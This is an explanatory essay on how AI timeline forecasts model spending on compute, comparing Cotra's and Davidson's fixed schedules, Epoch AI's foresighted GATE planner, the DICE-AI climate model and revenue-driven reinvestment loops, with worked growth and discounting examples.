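# How AI timeline models set investment: foresight versus revenue

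## How timeline models turn spending into arrival dates

AI timeline models are quantitative forecasts of when AI will cross some threshold of ability. The forecast year is called the arrival date. Most are about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most or all economically valuable work, or speed up economic growth as much as the industrial revolution did. To calculate an arrival date, a modeler has to specify how much will be spent on AI each year until then. Those amounts are harder to justify than they seem, because they depend partly on what investors believe about the event the modeler is trying to date.

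### From dollars to a date

Money spent on AI buys chips and research. Companies record spending on chips, data centers and power supply as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last for years. Much of it comes from the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle). Chips wear out, or newer chips make them uneconomic to run, so accountants spread the cost over the asset's expected life and call each year's share depreciation. A $30,000 chip with a five-year life uses $30,000 of cash this year but reduces reported profits by only $6,000 a year. A company can therefore look very profitable during a spending surge. For modelers, depreciation means that computing capacity shrinks unless companies keep buying chips.

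The chips supply computation, which the field counts in FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary sums a chip performs). Research makes each FLOP go further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute combines the two: it is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Tom Davidson's 2023 study of how fast AI might take off, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, splits it into three factors:

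effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. (Davidson's growth rates are continuous ones, so 28% a year means doubling every two and a half years.)

The next input is a guess about what a given amount of effective compute can do. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a training run of 10^32 FLOP using 2020 algorithms yields AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020, and a run of 10^36 FLOP yields AI that can perform all of them. The largest run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so full automation would require about 11.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute.

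Dividing the gap by the yearly growth rate gives the time to arrival. Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier model Davidson extended, had the three factors (spending, chips and algorithms) each growing at about 28% a year. That adds up to 84%, or 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, which closes the gap in about 32 years, in the mid-2050s. If spending stays flat and only chips and algorithms improve, closing the gap takes about 47 years, so the spending assumption alone moves the date by about fifteen years. This calculation is much cruder than either author's model, since both used wide probability distributions and growth rates that change over time.

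### Three ways to fill in the spending line

A model's investment rule determines how much people spend on AI in each period. Modelers have used three kinds.

A fixed schedule is a path the modeler writes down in advance. Spending depends on the calendar, or on the calendar plus some milestone.

Under foresighted optimization, a decision-maker chooses the whole path of spending that makes the future most valuable, given their beliefs about what AI will do. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, works this way. Its baseline assumes perfect foresight, meaning that the decision-maker's beliefs are certain and correct.

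Under revenue-driven reinvestment, spending depends on AI's current or past revenue. The simplest version is I = bR, where I is AI investment, R is AI revenue and b is the reinvestment ratio. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related loop, in which higher output finances more computing.

These approaches respond differently to news. Suppose everyone learned today for certain that AI would automate half of all work in 2035. A foresighted investor would start revising plans immediately. A fixed schedule would not change, and revenue-driven spending would not change this year because the news would not have raised revenue yet. If instead a price war halved AI revenue this year without affecting long-run prospects, revenue-driven investment would halve, while the foresighted investor would barely react.

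Economists had a version of this argument about saving long before AI. In Robert Solow's growth model of 1956, society saves a constant share s of its output Y, and the capital stock K changes each year by

change in K = sY − δK

where δ is the rate of depreciation. Nobody in the model decides on s. It is a habit that the economist reads off the data. Frank Ramsey had already asked in 1928 how much a nation *ought* to save, and in 1965 David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans built growth models on his approach. In the Ramsey model a household or planner chooses consumption C in every year t so as to maximize

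the sum over all years of u(C_t) / (1 + ρ)^t

where u measures the satisfaction that consumption brings and ρ is the rate at which the chooser discounts satisfaction that comes later. Saving is whatever the chooser doesn't consume. The best path obeys a short condition:

growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ) / θ

Here r is the return on capital and θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. When r is high relative to people's impatience, they consume less today and more later.

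Revenue-driven reinvestment is close to Solow's rule, with AI revenue in place of Y and b in place of s. One important difference is that s cannot exceed one in a closed economy, but b can, because Amazon can put retail profits or borrowed money into data centers. Foresighted optimization is Ramsey's rule, which does not necessarily lead to more investment now. People who expect to be rich in ten years also have a reason to consume more today, and if θ is high, that reason can outweigh the incentive to invest.

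Companies also discount the future, but in terms of money. A dollar received in ten years is worth 39 cents today at a 10% discount rate and 61 cents at 5%. Two investors who agree on the arrival date can therefore disagree about how much spending it justifies.

How well investors foresee AI's returns is a separate assumption from whose returns they care about. A company could predict the month transformative AI will arrive and still invest modestly, because rivals would copy its discoveries and customers would get most of the gains. A social planner, economists' term for an imagined decision-maker who maximizes society's welfare, could still expect little from AI. *GATE* combines perfect foresight with a social planner, though users can relax each assumption separately. Its developers chose the planner largely to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work.

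### Cotra's schedule: a rising willingness to pay

The best-known fixed schedule is in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft she wrote for Open Philanthropy. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* restates her question, she asked in which year an AI project could get enough computation to train a "transformative model", a single model which, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she quantified this change as growth ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

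Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the processing power of a human brain, to estimate how much computation transformative AI would require. Her estimates spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She then treated the date when that computation becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when transformative AI arrives. She acknowledged that the true date could be earlier if several specialized models transform the economy before any single model could, or later if data or training environments are scarce.

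Whether a training run is affordable depends on prices and on how much somebody is willing to pay, which Cotra models with an investment rule. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* takes the rule from her best-guess spreadsheet. Spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, about $200 billion, then grows at 3% a year. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes the rule differently, with spending starting at $1 billion in 2025 and doubling every two years up to the same ceiling. Growing from $1 billion to $200 billion takes between seven and eight doublings, so from that start the faster version reaches the ceiling around 2040 and the slower one around 2044. The slower version fits Davidson's own guess of about $4 billion for the largest run of 2030, which he describes as in line with Cotra's projections.

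Once spending reaches the ceiling, growth in effective compute drops from about 84% a year to about 59%. Davidson calculates that a 10,000-fold increase would then take 15 years instead of 11.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP at its peak and NASA in the Apollo years at about 0.8%. Cotra's ceiling of 1% for a single training run is higher than both. That seems reasonable as a guide to what a rich country can mobilize. It is a weaker guide for a company that has to earn the money back, because neither program had to turn a profit. Tying the limit to one country's output is also odd, since the likely spenders sell worldwide.

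Once spending reaches the ceiling, if the economy also grows at 3%, Cotra's schedule becomes Solow's rule, in which investment is a constant share of output each year, regardless of returns. When she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had spent most of her effort on the structure.

### Davidson's schedule: spending after the world "wakes up"

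Davidson kept the structure but put a step in the spending curve. He thought AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI at the time was in the tens of billions. In his view, governments, chipmakers and investors knew AI was important but were still badly underestimating it, and at some point they would "wake up". In the model, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, where "readily" means that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year.

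After that, spending on the largest run grows because the world spends more on computation in total and puts a larger share of it into a single run. In Davidson's model, the total grows at 22% a year. He got this figure by averaging the midpoints of three rough ranges, which he drew from the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, the growth of munitions output in wartime and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The share rises much faster, until one run uses about a tenth of the world's computation. Its exact growth rate is unclear, because Davidson gives 72% in the summary, 75% in one part of the full report and 110% in another. If the share has room to grow a hundredfold, that would take roughly six years at the lowest rate and four at the highest.

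With the 75% figure, spending on the largest run grows at about 97% a year at first (a factor of 2.6) and at 22% once the share reaches its maximum. Spending is capped at around 1% of world GDP, four or five times Cotra's cap, though in most simulations full automation comes before spending gets that high. Annual growth in inputs to hardware research also rises from about 4% to 17%, and growth in labor for software research rises from 20% to 25%. Davidson calls all these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

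Using Cotra's distribution of training requirements, he got a median year of 2043 for full automation of cognitive work, compared with her 2053 for transformative AI. He attributes about two years of the difference to a faster rise in the share of world output spent on a training run, and about six to AI speeding up research and growth before full automation. Some of that growth also increases spending, because he ties spending to GDP. If automation lifts GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run also grows four percentage points faster.

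Most of these figures are about supply. Davidson believed that after the wake-up the world would lack chip factories rather than willing buyers, so he asked how fast industry could expand and didn't model how buyers decide what to spend. That is a fair shortcut for the years after the wake-up, but it doesn't help explain the wake-up itself. In a note, he says the money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from impressive demonstrations that attract outside investors, and that he models neither in detail. These roughly correspond to the revenue-driven and foresighted rules, and the 6% trigger stands in for both.

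The spending schedules have held up better than one might expect of wild guesses. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that Cotra and Davidson were both fairly close on the growth of willingness to spend. Their big error was on algorithmic efficiency, which rose about 200% a year when they had expected about 30%.

A good fit over five years is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show what would happen to spending if AI revenue disappointed or lenders became less willing to lend. In Cotra's schedule, neither would affect spending, which is the same in 2035 whether AI earned ten billion dollars or ten trillion the year before.

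In Davidson's model, investors keep to their old pace until AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He estimates that automating 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year, so, in proportion, AI could already add about $3 trillion a year to the world economy by the time investment speeds up. Investors who foresaw this would have sped up sooner, while those who could spend only what AI had earned might well do so later, because a model that can do a job earns nothing until somebody pays for it.

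## The case for foresight: investing ahead of automation

Investors who expect AI to take over most of the world's work have a reason to buy chips long before AI earns much. *GATE* is a detailed attempt to calculate how many they should buy. The model's planner knows exactly how much computation each step of automation will require and spends accordingly, starting in 2025. Under the default settings, it spends about $25 trillion on AI that year, close to a quarter of gross world product (GWP), the total annual output of the world economy.

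The developers consider the resulting growth path implausible. But most of the assumptions behind it are conventional, so it's worth tracing which ones produce such a large number.

### The planner's problem

The planner chooses consumption per person, c, in every year so as to maximize

the integral over all future time of e^(−(ρ − n)t) · u(c_t), where u(c) = (c^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

This is Ramsey's problem with a particular formula for satisfaction. By default the discount rate ρ is 5% a year and population growth n is 0.25%. The default for θ is 1.45, so an extra dollar does a little over a third as much good once a person's consumption has doubled.

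Each year the planner divides world output Y among five uses:

consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + ordinary capital = Y

Ordinary capital covers everything else that lasts, such as factories, roads and houses. The starting values are roughly those of 2024: output of $110 trillion a year, with $200 billion going to AI chips, $100 billion to hardware research and $5 billion to software research. The planner can change all of these from the first year.

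AI revenue is not a separate item in this budget. Y includes AI's output along with everything else the economy produces, and the planner can invest any of it in data centers, whether it comes from chatbots or wheat farms.

The solution method makes the foresight very literal. A computer starts with a guess at the main decisions for each of about 160 years, then nudges all of them at once in whatever direction raises total welfare, and stops when it can't find an improvement. The spending figure for 2025 therefore comes out of the same calculation as the figure for 2100. (This can go wrong. Epoch AI warns in its guide to the model that strange results may be optimization errors, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether they survive.)

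### From dollars to digital workers

Money spent on chips adds to the stock of physical computation, Q, which follows

change in Q = (chip spending, net of adjustment costs) × H − 0.3 × Q

H is hardware efficiency, the computation a dollar of chips can perform in a year. The last term is depreciation, which removes 30% of the stock every year. The developers took that rate from failures among the 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer. Software efficiency, S, is the other part of effective compute.

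Both kinds of efficiency grow through research, by a rule of the same form:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × (efficiency so far)^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

| Default | Hardware | Software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth at the start | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
| Research spending at the start | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| λ, response to spending | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| φ, drag from past progress | 0.077 | 0.32 |
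| Most that efficiency can ever rise | 100,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

(The appendix of *GATE* isn't always consistent about these. The software limit is 10,000 in a table and 100,000 in the explanation that follows, for example.)

With λ at 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only a tenth, which for software means from 70% a year to 77%. Past progress makes further progress harder, much more so for software than for hardware, and growth also slows as efficiency approaches its limit. The planner therefore can't fit a decade of research into one year by spending more, and has to start early to have the results when they're needed.

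Better software improves every chip already installed, but hardware advances only benefit chips bought afterwards. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought this distinction was new in economic models of AI and essential to getting investment right. The planner has a reason to delay some chip purchases, because next year's chips will be better, but that reason doesn't apply to software research.

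The planner then divides effective compute between training models and running them. The share of tasks AI can do stays at 10% until capability reaches the equivalent of a training run of about 10^30.6 FLOP, then rises steadily with each order of magnitude to 100% at 10^36.5. Running a model for longer can partly make up for a smaller training run. By default, the maximum increase in computation per task is 100,000 times, which counts as much as a training run about 300 times larger.

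With these numbers, the planner is very close to automating new tasks in 2025. The largest training run at the start is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. With the most generous use of running time, it is equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, so a run some 230 times larger would be enough to start automating new tasks. The default stock of computing for running AI is 10^28 FLOP a year. A planner who diverted all of it to training could complete the larger run in a little over a year without buying any chips.

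The tasks at the edge of what AI can do would be expensive to run at first. Running costs also vary enormously between tasks. Doing one person's work takes 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest tasks and 10^24 on the hardest, before any improvement in software. At 2025 hardware prices, that is a tenth of a cent's worth of chips for the easiest and about $1 million's worth for the hardest. *GATE* calls AI systems that do such work "digital workers". Golub disliked the related idea of accumulating labor, because people accumulate chips and algorithms, and can switch the workers on and off.

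### What complementary tasks do to growth

Human and digital workers together perform a continuum of tasks, and the model combines the amounts of all the tasks, T_i, into one measure of labor:

T = (the integral over all tasks of T_i^(−0.65))^(−1/0.65)

The negative exponent makes the tasks complements, so that a shortage of one limits the value of having plenty of the others. Economists call the resulting drag on growth a Baumol effect. Output is then

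Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital and A is the general level of technology, which the developers hold constant. (The 0.65 in this formula is labor's share of income, and has nothing to do with the −0.65 above.)

Suppose AI supplies unlimited labor for a fraction f of tasks, and everyone who used to do them moves to the remaining ones. With K fixed, output rises by a factor of (1 − f)^(−1.65) compared with an economy without automation. This factor is 1.19 when f is 10%, 1.80 when it's 30%, 3.1 when it's 50% and 45 when it's 90%. The remaining tasks do limit output, since unlimited labor in half of all tasks only triples it, but going from 10% to 30% still raises output by half. If that takes two years, the economy grows 23% a year. If nobody can change jobs, the same step raises output by 29%, or about 13% a year.

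If AI's share of tasks rises quickly, extraordinary growth can happen without full automation or an unusual production function. Most of the dispute should be about how quickly that share will rise, and whether digital workers will be doing a task within a few months of becoming able to do it.

The model's results also depend heavily on its single exponent. Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of the two economists' podcast, point out that it applies to every pair of tasks, so that trimming a hedge has the same relationship to driving a bus as washing hair has to cutting it. Benzell advises users to assume stronger complementarity than the default, because the few tasks that are close complements will hold the economy back. Golub worries that the exponent stays fixed, since an AI that makes experienced workers more valuable today may replace them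 later. He thinks a changing exponent could alter many of the model's qualitative predictions. Both seem to me valid criticisms of the growth path, but neither gives an investor with foresight a reason to wait for revenue.

### Why the spending comes early

The planner keeps adding to AI investment until the last dollar does as much good there as it would as consumption today:

u′(c_today) = the sum over later years of e^(−ρt) × u′(c_t) × (extra output in year t)

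Here u′ is the value of one more dollar of consumption. Everything on the right-hand side lies in the future, so a chip that earns nothing in 2025 can still pass the test if it helps train the model that automates a tenth of the world's tasks in 2030. According to the *GATE* announcement, the investment "precedes AI value generation", and the planner moves resources out of conventional capital to pay for it.

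The amounts are so large because labor is so valuable. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's yearly labor compensation at about $50 trillion and argue that AI would capture much of it under full automation. Suppose that extra spending now brings full automation in year 10 instead of year 11. What it buys is one additional year of the benefits, received ten years from now. If the benefits are worth the whole $50 trillion and the discount rate is 5%, that year is worth

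$50 trillion / 1.05^10 = $30.7 trillion today

This is the most that anyone should pay for it. The answer depends heavily on the discount rate, the distance to automation and how much of the benefit the spender counts:

| Year gained | Discount rate | Counting all $50 trillion | Counting a tenth of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 10 | 5% | $30.7 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| Year 10 | 10% | $19.3 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
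| Year 20 | 5% | $18.8 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| Year 20 | 10% | $7.4 trillion | $0.7 trillion |

Even the smallest of these is more than the $500 billion that Potlogea and Ho cite for Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. That doesn't make any particular project worthwhile. The example gives the value of bringing automation forward by a year but not the cost, and $500 billion might bring it forward by only a month, or not at all.

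It also treats wages as if they were a gain. Wages that employers redirect to a company selling AI are revenue for that company, but moving $50 trillion from workers to the owners of chips doesn't by itself create anything for society. The social gain is the extra output from having digital workers as well as human ones. If the digital workforce were as productive as the human one and had enough machinery, it would add roughly the value of the wage bill, so $50 trillion is a reasonable round estimate of both the revenue and the social gain, though for different reasons.

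The planner in *GATE* would discount that year by more than 5%, because people will be richer by then. Rearranging Ramsey's condition gives r = ρ + θg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption grows 10% a year on the way to automation, r is 19.5%, and the $30.7 trillion falls to about $8 trillion.

Growth after automation pushes the other way. If an economy is growing 30% a year, being one year further along gives it 30% more output for as long as that growth lasts. The $50 trillion example leaves this out. The default results imply that this effect, together with the gains from partial automation, outweighs the planner's reluctance to sacrifice for people who will be much richer.

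### The cost of hurrying

Adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding a stock of capital quickly, might seem to favor patience. In *GATE* they make the planner start sooner. Let z be the chips added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. With the default settings, each dollar's worth of chips costs

((1 + 2z)^4 − 1) / (8z) dollars

For ordinary capital the equivalent is 1 + z/2. The difference is dramatic:

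| Added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost per dollar's worth of chips | Cost per dollar's worth of ordinary capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $1.34 | $1.05 |
| 30% | $2.31 | $1.15 |
| 50% | $3.75 | $1.25 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $1.50 |
| 200% | $39.00 | $2.00 |

The 2 in the chip formula is a timescale in years. It comes from a study of 635 chip factories, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent of 4 rests on much less evidence. The developers chose it from a range of 3 to 5, reasoning that chip supply is harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which they had assumed quadratic costs.

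Because costs are convex (they rise faster than the amount added), a planner who wants a huge stock of chips in 2032 saves money by building it up over seven years instead of two. Depreciation limits how early it makes sense to buy. At 30% a year, a chip bought seven years early has only about 12% of its original capacity left when it's needed. The industry's ability to grow lasts better, because the cost of expansion depends on additions relative to the existing stock. A larger stock this year therefore makes any given expansion cheaper next year.

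With supply represented this way, the planner can expand at any rate if it pays enough, so even spending trillions in the first year adds some capacity. In reality, beyond some point, more money doesn't produce more chips until new factories open. If the model had a fixed delay between paying for capacity and using it, the planner would probably still commit money early, but would have much less use for a $25 trillion budget in year one.

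### The default results, and what their authors make of them

The $25 trillion that Potlogea and Ho report for 2025 is 24% of GWP and about eighty times the $305 billion a year for chips and research that the model starts from. The announcement of *GATE* three months earlier gave a first-year figure of nearly $20 trillion, or 20%. In the model, the world economy then grows 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% at somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.

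Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, call this "far too aggressive to be plausible" and think it extremely unlikely that the economy will grow 23% in 2027. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their estimate. Benzell reasons that perhaps a quarter of work is remote work that AI could do without new machinery, and that nearly all of it would have to be automated by 2027 to produce that much growth, because reinvestment would not have had time to contribute much.

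Epoch AI says that the model's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not forecasts, and it trusts the qualitative patterns much more than the quantities. One condition has already failed, because investors spent far less than $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Ordinary growth in 2027 would therefore be evidence against the idea that the world invests as the planner does, but little evidence about what AI could have done with the money.

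Potlogea and Ho still think the results should change people's minds somewhat. They had expected bottlenecks to restrain growth more. With all three optional restraints switched on (uncertain investors, research benefits that spill over to others, and workers who can't change jobs), GWP still grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. They note that critics fault the model for leaving out robots, market power and the slow spread of new technology, which would reduce growth, but also for leaving out AI's contribution to research outside AI, which would increase it. They conclude that explosive growth is possible in more circumstances than they had thought, and that the world may be investing too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm AI could do.

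The argument from bottlenecks is the better one. Critics on both sides can be right without their objections canceling out, and the missing robots matter most in the early years, when the model's investment is hardest to believe. The model's results are also robust partly because its developers assume that enough computation will eventually automate every task, so users can postpone the takeoff but can't prevent it. When Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the online version would accept, he still got growth of about 10% by around 2030. Fradkin tried automating tasks over a narrower range of computation, which by the paper's formula raises the computation needed for the first new tasks about fortyfold, and the boom moved from 2027 to 2028.

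Potlogea and Ho admit that they don't know why real investors spend so much less. They mention fear of regulation or special taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism as possible reasons. They also allow that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. This last possibility deserves more weight. Someone deciding whether to build a data center knows about permits, power connections and customers who take two years to sign a contract, which the planner doesn't have to deal with.

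Epoch AI has kept the broad result. Its impact report for 2025 describes a possible future in which the world reinvests over a fifth of its yearly output in AI.

### A second planner, with smaller expectations

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) also use a planner with perfect foresight, but they mostly expect less of AI. Their model, DICE-AI, adds an AI sector to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. They consider two futures. In one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and output per person grows about 2.1% a year. In the other, it resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% by 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI.

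The optimal share of output to invest in AI first falls and then rises. In the information-technology future, leaving climate damage aside, the share is about 2.1% in 2050 and 3.7% in 2100. Two effects of AI cause this pattern, and Ye and colleagues separate them by running the model with only one at a time.

AI makes research more productive, which raises productivity throughout the economy. In the model this effect is

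extra productivity growth = constant × (AI output above its baseline) × A^(−β)

where A is the level of productivity and β is positive. The higher productivity already is, the more AI it takes to raise it further, because new ideas get harder to find. The best time to invest is therefore early, and with this effect alone the optimal share declines.

AI also automates tasks, which Ye and colleagues represent as a gradual rise in capital's share of income. The full benefit takes decades to appear, so with this effect alone the optimal investment share generally rises. When both effects are included, research dominates at first and automation later.

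*GATE* has only the second of these effects, since it holds general productivity constant, yet its planner spends heavily from the first year. This seems to be because automation in *GATE* can be completed. Spending more now brings full automation sooner, and everything after that is worth far more than everything before. In DICE-AI, the capital share gradually approaches a ceiling, so there is no comparable date to bring forward.

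The size of the early investment in DICE-AI depends mostly on which future the planner expects. Ye and colleagues don't state the 2025 amounts, but they report climate spending of $0.04 trillion that year under the best climate policy, and the ratio of climate spending to AI investment. Dividing that spending by the ratio gives about $4 trillion of AI investment in the information-technology future and about $20 trillion in the industrial-revolution future. The published figures are heavily rounded, so the first amount could be anywhere from $2 trillion to $9 trillion and the second from $14 trillion to $30 trillion.

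The second range includes the $25 trillion from *GATE*, which is some reassurance that the number isn't a quirk of one team's equations. DICE-AI has no rising cost of expansion, and its AI works partly through a different channel, but a planner who foresees an industrial revolution would still invest tens of trillions of dollars in it immediately. This agreement is no evidence that actual investors would do so, because both teams assumed the foresight and the planner. Even in the modest future, the planner would invest trillions of dollars in 2025, which suggests that the planner's viewpoint explains a good part of the gap between these models and reality, whatever one believes about AI.

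The planner in DICE-AI also looks far ahead when deciding how much to invest. In the industrial-revolution future, it invests 5.1% of output in AI in 2100 if climate policy is weak, and 12.7% if the world keeps warming below 2°C. The share is lower under weak policy because climate damage reduces the later returns on AI.

### Should a model choose the saving rate at all?

Golub thinks a social planner is a reasonable starting point. He points out that, with sufficiently complete markets, competitive investors would spend the same as the planner, except where research benefits people who don't pay for it. He wishes the analysis had examined how taxes, subsidies or a race between companies would move investment away from that benchmark, and he thinks the effect on timelines could be large.

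Benzell's objection is more basic. He thinks the planner's preferences serve only to determine how much the world saves, and do so in a confusing and unrealistic way. A year earlier, he had told one of the developers to let users set the saving rate themselves. Government deficits can change national saving. Automation would also move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and a single representative household can't capture that. Fradkin felt less strongly, noting that economists have learned a lot from other models with a representative household.

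Benzell proposes replacing Ramsey's rule with Solow's. This would make the model easier to understand and remove the $25 trillion. But researchers could then no longer use the model for the question it is best suited to, which is how much it would be worth spending if the expected automation were really coming.

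## The case for revenue: investing what AI earns

Benzell wanted a simple saving rate for the whole economy, and revenue-driven reinvestment applies the same idea to AI alone. Nobody in such a model needs to know when AI will automate anything. Customers pay for existing AI, and companies spend the money on chips to build better AI, which earns more.

Whether this loop takes off or peters out depends on how strongly each step responds to the one before it.

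### A stock of chips and what it earns

Let Q be the stock of computing, valued at what it would cost to replace today. The rule then needs four equations:

investment = b × revenue

revenue = constant × capability^v

capability = constant × Q^k

change in Q = investment − δ × Q

Here b is the reinvestment ratio and δ is the share of chips that drop out of use each year. The exponents v and k are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%, so if v is 0.5, AI that is 1% more capable earns about 0.5% more. (Capability has no natural unit, but only the product of v and k will matter, and the unit cancels out of that.)

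Dividing the last equation by Q gives the growth rate of the stock:

growth of Q = b × revenue / Q − δ

Suppose the industry has $150 billion worth of chips, earns $100 billion a year from them, and loses 25% of the stock to depreciation each year. If companies reinvest 60% of revenue, they buy $60 billion of chips, which is 40% of the stock. After depreciation, the stock grows 15% a year and would double in five years. If they spend 150% of revenue, they buy $150 billion of chips, and the stock grows 75% a year and would double in about fifteen months. Companies need to spend 37.5% of revenue just to keep the stock constant.

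In the second case, the companies have to raise at least $50 billion a year from outside finance, and more once they have paid for staff and electricity.

### Speeding up, holding steady or fading

Those growth rates apply only to the first year. Growth after that depends on the product of the two elasticities, ε = v × k, which is the percentage by which revenue rises when the stock of computing rises by 1%.

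If ε is below one, revenue grows more slowly than the stock. Each year's purchases are then a smaller fraction of what the companies already own, and growth fades. If ε is exactly one, revenue keeps up and growth holds steady. Above one, purchases become an ever larger fraction of the stock, so growth speeds up. This is how the example looks once the stock has doubled to $300 billion, with companies still reinvesting 60%:

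| ε | Revenue | Investment | Growth of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $141 billion | $85 billion | 3% |
| 1 | $200 billion | $120 billion | 15% |
| 1.2 | $230 billion | $138 billion | 21% |

The reinvestment ratio doesn't affect which row applies. With ε at 0.5, the stock stops growing at $384 billion if companies invest 60% of revenue and at $2.4 trillion if they invest 150%. Similarly, in Solow's model, a higher saving rate makes a country richer but doesn't make it grow faster forever. But an arrival date may depend on the level the stock reaches. If transformative AI takes $1 trillion of computing, companies that invest 150% get there and companies that invest 60% never do, at least while chips and algorithms stay as they are.

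World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes explosive growth as the case in which each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. AI can be profitable without causing explosive growth, so this is not a test of profitability. With ε at 0.5, an extra dollar of chips in the example earns 33 cents in its first year and $1.33 over its life. Growth still fades because the next dollar earns less.

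### Cheaper chips

The example so far has held chip prices constant, but computing has become cheaper. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw capacity grew by over 200% a year. Spending therefore rose roughly 2.4-fold each year while capacity tripled, so a dollar bought about a quarter more capacity each year. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2025) assumes that a dollar buys 40% more each year.

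We can include this by multiplying investment in the last of the four equations by H, the amount of computing a dollar buys compared with today, as *GATE* does. Suppose chips improve by 40% a year, which is Nesov's figure, and revenue stays at $100 billion, of which companies reinvest 60%. The stock then grows 15% in the first year and 24% in the second, when at constant prices it would have grown 10%. Its growth eventually settles at 40% a year. If revenue instead responds to computing, with ε at 0.5, the stock's growth settles at 96% a year and spending rises by 40% a year.

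A loop too weak to speed up by itself can still amplify progress from elsewhere, such as better algorithms, which raise capability and revenue without any new chips. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the stock in this example would eventually grow almost sixfold a year. The equations leave out chip factories and power stations, which would run short well before that.

(The 25% has to mean chips that fail or that companies switch off. Accounting depreciation also covers the value that old chips lose when better ones appear, and subtracting that from the physical stock would treat cheaper chips as a loss of computing.)

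### Several loops at once

AI also helps researchers improve AI, and this research loop can combine with the revenue loop to sustain an acceleration even when each is too weak to do so alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for this by modeling a network of research sectors where ideas get harder to find. Automation counteracts this difficulty because progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

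A small example shows how loops combine. Take two stocks, algorithms and computing, and suppose that a 1% increase in either raises the yearly additions to itself by 0.5% and the additions to the other by 0.6%. If only one of them grew, it would slow down, since a 1% larger stock would bring only 0.5% more additions. When both are 1% larger, the additions to each rise by 1.1%, and growth speeds up. With more stocks, the test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of the table of responses exceeds one. (The eigenvalue plays the part of the 1.1 here, for a group of stocks growing in step.)

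In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, where output heads to infinity in finite time. The simulation includes both kinds of loop, so it isn't evidence that revenue alone could produce a singularity.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same mathematics to AI development. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in inputs from outside the system. In their model, it happens when the strengths of three loops add up to more than one:

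| Loop | How it works | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core | Better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI | a × c / (1 − s) |
| Training | Better AI raises output, which pays for training compute and data | v × (k + d) |
| Research compute | Better AI raises output, which pays for compute that researchers use to find better algorithms | a × v × r / (1 − s) |

Each letter is an elasticity. Capability responds to algorithmic efficiency (a), training compute (k) and data (d), and output responds to capability (v). The pace of algorithmic improvement responds to capability (c), research compute (r) and the algorithms already found (s, which must be below one). The simple reinvestment rule is the v × k part of the second row.

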